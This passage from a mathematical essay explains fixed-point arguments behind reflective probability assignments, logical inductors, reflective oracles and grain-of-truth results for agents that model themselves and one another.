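2. Let assignments converge if their probabilities converge for each sentence separately. A is then compact. With this notion of convergence, even the lists (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on converge, to the list of zeros.
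3. For each assignment p in A, let F(p) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about p.
4. F(p) is nonempty, because we can interpret the symbol P as p itself. It is also convex, since mixing two certainties gives a certainty.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some p belongs to F(p). This p satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's theorem also requires F to have a closed graph. This means that if pₙ converges to p, qₙ converges to q, and each qₙ is in F(pₙ), then q is in F(p). This is equivalent to upper hemicontinuity when the space is compact and each set of answers F(p) is closed.

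To check it, suppose a < p(φ) < b. Since pₙ(φ) converges to p(φ), pₙ(φ) lies strictly between a and b for all large enough n. For those n, qₙ assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", so its limit q does too. This step fails if ≤ replaces <. For example, if pₙ(φ) = 0.5 + 1/n, no pₙ satisfies "P(φ) ≤ 0.5", so every qₙ can assign that statement probability 0. Then q also assigns it probability 0, even though p satisfies it.

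An auditor should also check that the proof uses the extension of Kakutani's theorem that Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each published in 1952, because the original theorem covers only finite-dimensional sets. The proof also assumes that T makes no claims of its own about P. If T included the axiom "P(φ) = 0.9", an accurate description of an assignment with p(φ) = 0.2 would contradict that axiom, and F(p) would be empty.

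Readers of the 2013 draft found two smaller errors. The main theorem was missing a prime mark, so it covered only sentences without the symbol P, for which the result is trivial. The draft's three axioms for coherence also did not guarantee that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ". Requiring equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities fixes this.

### A true principle that the system cannot accept

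The reflection principle is true of the assignment, but the system cannot believe it. Let H be true exactly when P(H) < 1. Reflection implies that P(H) = 1, because if P(H) were less than 1, the system would be certain that P(H) < 1, and therefore certain of H.

Suppose the system gave positive probability to the claim "P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle". Whenever that claim holds, the argument about H holds too, so P(H) = 1 and H is false. The system would then give positive probability to H being false, which contradicts P(H) = 1. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* presents this result and adds that the system can be certain of the first part of the claim, that P is coherent.

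*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) finds a similar limit in a minimal set of axioms for probability. Suppose we add the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. Let H be the sentence "H does not have probability 1". If H had probability 1, then by the new axiom "H has probability 1" would too. These two sentences contradict each other, so they can't both have probability 1, and therefore H does not have probability 1. This proves H, and since the system assigns probability 1 to whatever it proves, H has probability 1, which is a contradiction. According to the paper, the principle might still be true in some models of the original axioms, so the contradiction comes from making it an axiom.

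A designer who wants an AI system to verify its own reasoning or a successor's therefore cannot simply add the reflection principle to the system's beliefs. The Löbian obstacle creates the same difficulty for systems that use proofs.

### The price in nonstandard numbers

The standard model of arithmetic contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The usual axioms also have nonstandard models, which contain additional numbers larger than all of these. If an assignment is coherent and reflective, and its probabilities are countably additive, it gives probability zero to the standard model. The proof again uses H:

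1. P(H) = 1, as before.
2. By reflection, the system is certain that P(H) > 1 − 1/n, for each n = 1, 2, 3, …
3. By countable additivity, all these statements hold together with probability 1.
4. H also has probability 1. So with probability 1, P(H) is below 1 but above 1 − 1/n for every ordinary n.
5. The standard model has no such number, because any number below 1 is also below 1 − 1/n for some ordinary n.

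The difference between 1 and P(H) is therefore infinitesimal, meaning that it is smaller than any ordinary positive fraction and its reciprocal exceeds every ordinary whole number. The system can be nearly right about itself without contradiction only because its error is this small.

The assignment gives probability 1 to the sentence "for some n, P(H) ≤ 1 − 1/n", but probability 0 to "P(H) ≤ 1 − 1/n" for each particular n. As Campbell-Moore points out, it badly fails the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities of "one of the numbers from 0 to n has property F". So if such a system is certain that an event happens at some step, we cannot infer that the event is likely by any particular step. The procrastination paradox has the same form.

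Giving up countable additivity allows a different interpretation. Suppose we use only standard theories, in which the numbers are the ordinary ones and P stands for an actual function. Let T₀ be the set of sentences that all these theories contain, and take a coherent, reflective assignment over T₀. For each sentence φ, assign the measure P(φ) to the set of standard theories that contain φ. Two sentences that pick out the same set are equivalent in T₀, so the measure is well defined. If two sets are disjoint, T₀ implies that their sentences are not both true, so their measures add.

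The resulting measure is finitely additive and satisfies the reflection principle, and every theory it covers is standard. But it is like a lottery over all whole numbers in which some number is certain to win, yet each number has probability 0. The probabilities of sentences are those of a reflective assignment, so the Gaifman condition still fails for H.

Requiring the Gaifman condition has its own drawback. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that a probability function that satisfies this condition and gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1 must give every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. For example, suppose no whole number has a certain checkable property. For each number, the claim that it has the property can be disproved from the axioms, so the probability that any claim in a finite list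 of these is true is 0. The condition then requires "some number has it" to have probability 0 too, even if nobody can prove that none does. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such a function, so no program can compute it.

Without requiring the Gaifman condition, Mercier and colleagues construct probabilities that a program can approach in the limit, but someone running the program can never tell how close its current value is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They think these probabilities are as useless to finite reasoners as undefinable ones.

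### Ranges instead of single numbers

Campbell-Moore keeps the standard numbers by letting some sentences have only a range of probabilities. The construction extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which starts with no sentences labeled true or false and adds labels in stages. Later stages keep all earlier labels, so the process preserves order and reaches a fixed point for much the same reason as in Tarski's lattice theorem, without needing continuity or convexity.

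This process can give a sentence about a coin an exact probability, but it may never settle G. The theory may then imply only that G's probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive. If the underlying probabilities are countably additive, the construction satisfies a version of the Gaifman condition.

Campbell-Moore also restates the principle of introspection using a truth predicate. In this version, if it is true that a sentence has probability at least r, then the system is certain that it does. The restated principle is consistent because the theory need not count either "P(G) ≥ 0.5" or its negation as true. However, the system may have no useful probability for the sentences that caused the problem, and a decision that depends on one of them needs a further rule.

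### Logical induction and continuous traders

Neither construction gives a program that computes its own probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such a program, which revises its probabilities every day and becomes accurate about itself over time.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. Each day, traders see the prices and place orders, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits it.

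The traders' orders depend on the prices, and the market must set prices that allow for those orders. Garrabrant and colleagues break the circle with Brouwer's theorem:

1. On a given day, a trader's strategy mentions finitely many sentences, say k. Their possible prices form the cube [0, 1]ᵏ, which is compact and convex.
2. Define a map that adds the trader's order for each sentence to its price, and replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0.
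3. If orders vary continuously with prices, the map is continuous, so it has a fixed point.
4. At the fixed point, the trader buys a share only if its price is already $1, and sells only if it is already $0. Neither trade can make a profit.

Suppose a trader buys one share of G when its price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. The map sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0. It has no fixed point, so no price clears the market. Suppose instead that the trader buys one share at prices up to 0.4, sells one at prices of 0.6 or more, and orders (0.5 − p)/0.1 shares in between. At a price of 0.5 the trader orders nothing, so that price clears the market.

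The assumption that trading strategies are continuous holds by design, unlike many hypotheses in formal arguments about AI systems, which need evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues build every strategy from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximums and a form of division whose divisor is never below 1. All these operations are continuous, so a trader can switch from buying to selling over as narrow a range of prices as it likes, but cannot jump from one to the other at a single price. They compare this to seeing prices with only finite precision.

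An approximate fixed point is enough for the program. On day n, it searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The search ends because, by continuity, all prices close enough to the exact fixed point qualify. Over all days, the trader gains at most $1. To cover every efficient trader at once, the program runs the search against a single trading firm that combines their trades within budgets. If any of these traders could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too.

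### Self-referential sentences in the market

For each day n, let Gₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices converge to 0.8.

To see why, suppose the price were at most 0.78 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share whenever this happens, and smaller amounts as the price rises to 0.79. Each full share costs at most 78 cents and pays $1. If the trader waits for each share to pay before buying the next, its losses stay bounded while its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market. A seller could do the same if prices stayed well above 0.8.

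Each Gₙ is still either true or false, depending on whether the price is slightly below 0.8. But no efficient trader can reliably predict which, and to such a trader Gₙ looks 80% likely to be true. The error, which was infinitesimal in Christiano and colleagues' assignment, is here an ordinary number that shrinks over time.

If a logical inductor's language contains sentences that are true exactly when their own price is below 0.5, its prices need more and more digits, without limit. Suppose the system could use only whole percentages. A trader could buy one share of each sentence at prices up to 0.49, sell one at 0.50 or above, and vary its order continuously in between. No price falls in between, so the trader would gain at least 50 cents on every sentence. The same strategy works at any fixed precision, so a system that stores its probabilities in a fixed number of digits cannot be a logical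 inductor for such a language.

A logical inductor's trust in its future probabilities also depends on continuity. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, it should already give the sentence at least p. This fails when the threshold is sharp. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its future probability is below 0.5. If the inductor learns that this probability will be at least 0.5, it should conclude that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 near the threshold, which makes the principle hold in the limit.

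Logical inductors also do not rule out nonstandard numbers. If arithmetic is consistent, the probability a logical inductor gives to "no proof of a contradiction has fewer than a million symbols" approaches 1, and the same holds for any other length. But the probability it gives to "arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 even in the limit, so it also fails the Gaifman condition.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. Its guarantees apply only in the limit or have poor bounds on how long they take to hold, so they don't establish how accurate a particular system is about itself at a particular time.

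### Can a space of agents contain every continuous policy?

Suppose X is a space of agents, and each agent observes one other agent and then takes action A with some probability. A policy is then a continuous function from X to [0, 1]. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant asked whether some space X has a continuous map onto [0, 1]^X, the space of all such functions, so that every continuous policy belongs to some agent. If so, Lawvere's diagonal argument, applied to [0, 1], would also prove Brouwer's theorem in one dimension.

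If the agents are program texts, they form a discrete space, so every policy on them is continuous. One such policy answers 1 about agent y if h(y, y), y's answer about itself, is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. By the diagonal argument, no agent has this policy, so the agents cannot cover every continuous policy. Theorems about agents that are programs therefore use other methods, such as reflective oracles, which can randomize.

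Compactness usually helps, but here it is an obstacle. If X is a compact metric space, then h is uniformly continuous, so a single limit on how fast answers change applies to every agent's policy. But some continuous policies change faster. For example, if every policy on [0, 1] had Lipschitz constant 1,000, no agent could have the square root function as its policy. Mathematicians who replied to Garrabrant extended this argument to many noncompact spaces.

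A one-to-one correspondence between agents and policies also cannot be continuous in both directions. If it were, the diagonal argument would give a fixed point for every continuous map of [0, 1] to itself, and that fixed point would vary continuously with the map. But suppose a map adds t to each number and clips the result to [0, 1]. Its only fixed point is 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, so the chosen fixed point must jump at t = 0.

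*Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) gives the broadest negative answer. It applies whenever [0, 1]^X has an exponential topology, a notion of nearness for functions under which a continuous family of policies is the same thing as a continuous function of two variables. Garrabrant also stated the problem without a topology on the policies, asking only for a continuous h(x, y) that includes every continuous policy. McCallum's theorem does not settle this version for the spaces X where [0, 1]^X has no exponential topology.

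McCallum also studies a way around the obstacle that uses two notions of nearness on the same set of agents, a finer one for when they make decisions and a coarser one for when they are observed. The agents' policies must be continuous in the coarser sense, but the diagonal policy n(h(y, y)) uses y in both roles, so it may be continuous only in the finer sense. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) emphasizes that the argument therefore needs an extra condition, which does not follow from having an agent for every policy. So Brouwer's theorem is not simply a special case of Lawvere's for ordinary topological spaces.

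*The Countable Reals* (2024) gives a positive answer in a mathematical universe that lacks the law of excluded middle. In this universe, the whole numbers map onto all infinite sequences of numbers from [0, 1]. The whole numbers then serve as X, and Lawvere's argument proves Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. This is possible because, without excluded middle, one cannot assume that every number is either below 0.5 or not, so the sharp rule that makes program texts fail is not available as a function.

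## Checking theorems about agents that model one another

A system that predicts itself can run into a contradiction, and so can two agents that predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and access to each other's code. If both could predict perfectly, the first would copy the second's choice and the second would reverse the first's, but no pair of choices satisfies both conditions.

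Two programs can't predict each other by running each other's code, because the first would run the second, which would run the first, and so on without end. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program finishes, would not be enough, because it does not cover programs that use the oracle.

### The grain of truth problem

A player could instead learn about its rival by watching it play. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each strategy the rival might use, and updates the weights after every round. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that in an infinitely repeated game, such learners eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Their main assumption is that each learner's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight, however small, to the strategies its rivals actually use.

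The hypothesis is hard to satisfy when the rivals are learning too. Suppose two players of repeated Matching Pennies each assume that the other flips a coin of fixed bias. Each plays a best reply to its estimate of that bias, so neither flips a coin of fixed bias, and both priors give the rival's true strategy zero weight. Adding these strategies to the priors changes the best replies, which must then be added too.

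A prior over all computable strategies doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose some program used such a prior and always made the best reply. A rival could run that program, find which side it was more likely to play, and choose so as to win at least half the time. This rival is computable, so the prior gives it some weight, and the program should come to predict it and win almost every round. The program can't do that against a rival that wins at least half the time, so no such program exists.

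Some small classes of strategies contain a best reply to any mixture of their own members. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some step t, or forever, and defects permanently once anyone has defected. The difficulty is finding a class that has this property and also contains every computable strategy.

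### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting programs consult a device that sometimes answers at random. A query to this reflective oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may flip coins and may consult the same oracle, but it must finish with probability 1 and return 0 or 1. The rules are:

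- If the probability is above p, the oracle must answer 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle must answer 0.
- If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias.

Repeated queries get independent answers, even when they are identical.

Now let M query the oracle about whether M will return 1 with probability above 0.5, and then return the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because M would then do the opposite. Suppose instead that the oracle answers 1 with probability x, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 0.5, then 1 − x is above 0.5 and the rules require x = 1. If x is above 0.5, they require x = 0. Only x = 0.5 is consistent. M then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the only case in which the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

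### Where the existence proof needs convexity

An oracle has to satisfy these rules for all programs at once. The proof that one exists resembles the proof for a language with its own probability function:

1. Describe a candidate by two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The second gives each program's supposed probability of returning 1. The space of all such pairs of lists is a product of intervals. As in the earlier proof, it is convex, and compact under entry-by-entry convergence.
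2. For each candidate, define a set of acceptable revisions. A revised answer must be 1 if the program's supposed probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.
3. Revise each program's probability by looking one step ahead. If the next step is a coin flip or a query, the new value is the average of the values for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the program has returned 0 or 1, that is the value.
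4. Each set of revisions is nonempty, closed and convex, because every entry is either one fixed number or a whole interval.
5. The graph is closed, again because the rules that force an answer use strict inequalities. A tie imposes no condition, and the one-step averages are continuous.
6. By the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, some candidate is among its own revisions.

At this fixed point, a program's listed probability is at least its chance of returning 1 and at most 1 minus its chance of returning 0. If the program finishes with probability 1, these bounds are equal, so the list is correct and the oracle follows the rules.

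The proof needs the set of allowed answers at a tie to be convex. If the oracle had to answer a tie with a definite 0 or 1, the map would have no fixed point, because of the program that does the opposite of its own forecast.

### From oracles to Nash equilibria

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that simulates the world once with each action and then returns 1 with probability

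(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities in the two simulations. E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle about E and 1/2, and takes the answer as its action. It therefore always takes a best action, and it can act randomly only when the two are tied.

The simulated world may contain other agents that choose in the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on these queries. In Matching Pennies, if the second player favored heads, the first would always play heads. The second would then always play tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning excludes every other bias, so both players must choose heads with probability 0.5.

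Conversely, any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can find an oracle for a finite set of queries, provided their programs consult the oracle only about queries in that set and a bounded number of times. For n such queries, with at most B consultations per program, Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers to all n queries. For the program that reverses its own forecast, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players.

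As Fallenstein and colleagues claim, their result provides a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world instead of entries on a special list. But it gives no independent reason to expect equilibrium play, because the oracle's random answers serve the same purpose as mixed strategies in Nash's theorem. Both make a set of two options convex by filling in the probabilities between them. In Matching Pennies, each agent is indifferent between heads and tails at equilibrium, so it chooses heads exactly half the time because of the oracle's answers and not because of its own utilities.

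### The price of the oracle

The theorem makes the substantial assumption that the oracle's answers are independent. If the second player could ask the first player's question and get the same answer, it would know the first player's choice and win every time. The theorem therefore needs randomness that no other agent can predict, so that each agent learns the other's probabilities but not its action.

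There are also many reflective oracles, and the theory does not select one. Suppose two robots approach each other on a road, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. Each gets 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. In equilibrium, both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. If one robot uses an oracle for keeping left and the other uses one for keeping right, they collide every time, although each reasons perfectly according to its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify in general, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

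No program can be a reflective oracle. Suppose some program were one and always halted. We could then write a program M that estimates, to within 0.1, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, 0.5). M returns 0 if the estimate is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. If M returns 0, the oracle must always answer 0, so the estimate is at most 0.1, which contradicts its being at least 0.5. If M returns 1, the oracle must always answer 1, so the estimate is at least 0.9, which contradicts its being below 0.5.

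### An oracle that a program can approach

Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, extending a 2016 result by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. As with the probabilities that Mercier and colleagues constructed, a program can make guesses that converge to such an oracle, but there is no way to tell from the guesses how close they are. A simpler limit-computable question is whether a given program ever finishes. One can run the program, guessing "no" at first and switching to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but someone who sees "no" after a million steps can't tell whether it is final.

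The program for the oracle searches through partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle covers the first k queries and uses only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The search runs the relevant programs for k steps and rejects any partial oracle that already breaks the rules. It then extends one that passes to level k + 1, changing earlier answers by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, and backtracks if no extension works. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search can backtrack to it only finitely many times. The search never runs out of candidates, because rounding a true reflective oracle gives an acceptable partial oracle at every level. The proof that a true reflective oracle exists again uses the infinite-dimensional Kakutani theorem.

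Once the search has settled on its level-10 choice, later changes to those answers total at most 0.001. But an agent that has to act at noon cannot know whether the search has settled. It can act on the current guess, but the search may later backtrack and show that the guess was wrong. Two agents that stop the same search at different times may also use different oracles, which brings back the problem of the two robots.

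### What the grain of truth result proves

Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem for the class of all strategies that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can carry out, which includes every computable strategy. They construct a single strategy in the class that serves as a prior over all the others, and prove that a best reply to it is also in the class. These programs refer to their own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. Lattimore and Hutter's work on discounting shows that best replies exist.

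In a known, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with this prior eventually play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, ordinary Bayesian players may never explore enough to find out. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random with probability equal to its current weight, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. With this method, the probability that each player's strategy is within any fixed tolerance of a best reply tends to 1. Some such strategies are limit-computable.

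An agent that relies on this result has to wait for the search for the oracle's answers to converge and for play to settle over repeated rounds. The theorems give no bound on how long either takes.

The new class fails one condition of an earlier theorem that seemed to rule out any such result. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions at once in games like Matching Pennies. The condition that fails is, roughly, that for every randomized strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one whose moves the randomized strategy always makes with at least some fixed probability. The new class contains a strategy that at step t queries the oracle for what the t-th program would do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic program in the class differs from it at some step.

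Dean Foster and Peyton Young raise an objection that is harder to answer. They add a small random real number to each payoff. Exact ties between actions then have probability zero, so rational players stop randomizing, and in Matching Pennies they cannot both predict each other and play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which excludes arbitrary real perturbations, and that their oracle can create exact ties. It can do this because it may assign any probabilities to programs that never finish, and these programs affect the players' beliefs.

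The reply is enough to defend the theorem, but it shows how much the result depends on exact ties. A real agent that estimates the values of two actions as 0.5003 and 0.4998 takes the first. To behave like the agents in the theorem, it would have to approximate the oracle's random answers directly, because it could not work out how to randomize from better estimates of the two values.

### The reflective universal inductor

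In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) regard the oracle's freedom over unfinished programs as a drawback because it lets arbitrary probabilities into an agent's beliefs. Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor, is a predictor that averages the forecasts of all programs in a certain class, giving each a fixed weight. The programs may consult an oracle about the predictor itself. The average leaves out the probability that a program never finishes.

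| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does program M return 1 with probability above p? | Does the predictor give the next bit a probability above p? |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Queries | No limit | A program must set a limit before its first query for each output bit |
| Planning | Best plan over an infinite future | Approximate plans over a finite number of steps |

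The existence proof uses the same infinite-dimensional Kakutani theorem, and the limit on queries is there to make the predictor continuous. Without the limit, a program could ask one new question after another and return 1 at the first "yes". If the oracle says "yes" to each of the first 100 questions with probability 0.01, and "no" to all the rest, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.634. With a million questions and a probability of one in a million each, the figure is 0.632. As the number of questions grows, every answer converges to "no", but under an oracle that always says "no" the program never returns anything, so its probability of returning 1 jumps from about 0.632 to 0 in the limit.

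The same program doesn't break the proof for reflective oracles. In the limit the program runs forever, so a reflective oracle may assign it any value, including 0.632. This freedom keeps the graph closed in the earlier proof. Meulemans and colleagues remove it and use the limit on queries instead.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents using the inductor can exist in worlds that the inductor's own class covers, which solves the grain of truth problem for these agents. They do not know whether the inductor is unique for a given prior, so the problem of choosing one remains. The existence proof also gives no method for computing an inductor.

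If the agents plan increasingly far ahead with shrinking errors, their play converges to a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. This differs from a Nash equilibrium because the agents also predict their own actions, and may treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of such an agent can therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

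With a fixed planning horizon, convergence can fail. Meulemans and colleagues prove this with an example like this one. An agent with discount factor 0.9 receives a reward of 0.85 per step as long as it has only ever pressed button A. Pressing B gives no reward the first time, and 1 for each consecutive press after that. Always pressing B gives a discounted average reward of 0.9, so it is the better plan. But suppose the agent plans one step ahead and expects to press A after that. It then expects no reward from pressing B once, so it presses A forever, which confirms its prediction that it would press A. The agent's prior contains the truth, but the agent never tries the action that would correct its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues choose the prior to produce this failure, so the proof does not show that the failure is common.

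### Deterministic programs that read each other's code

Matching Pennies has no near-equilibrium without randomness. When two deterministic programs both finish, one loses the dollar and would have won by choosing the other side. If one program has more computing time, it may be able to run the other to completion and win every round. An auditor would therefore classify as empty the conclusion that play between these programs reaches an equilibrium.

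Other games do not need randomness. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other player's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program, because the remaining copy would then defect. Checking this requires no fixed-point theorem. However, one extra space in either copy ends the cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues cite a line of work on agents that can read each other's code, including a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

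An equilibrium proof can also rely on an ordering of the choices instead of convexity. Suppose two delivery robots each choose a whole-number speed from 1 to 10, and each does best by matching the other's speed up to a limit of 6. Raising one robot's speed never lowers the other's best reply, so Tarski's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which neither robot randomizes. There are six such equilibria, one for each shared speed from 1 to 6, so the robots still need a way to select one.

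When a game does need randomness, limited precision does little harm. Suppose an equilibrium requires a probability of 1/3 and the device can use only multiples of 1/256. The nearest multiple is 85/256, which is off by about 0.0013. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a rival with two actions can gain at most about 0.0026 by exploiting the difference.

Secrecy matters much more than precision. Software usually generates random numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a stored number, the seed. A rival that can read both the code and the seed can compute every choice in advance, so the program is deterministic to that rival. If the seed comes from a physical source that the rival cannot read, the equilibrium argument can be repaired, even if the rival can read all the code.
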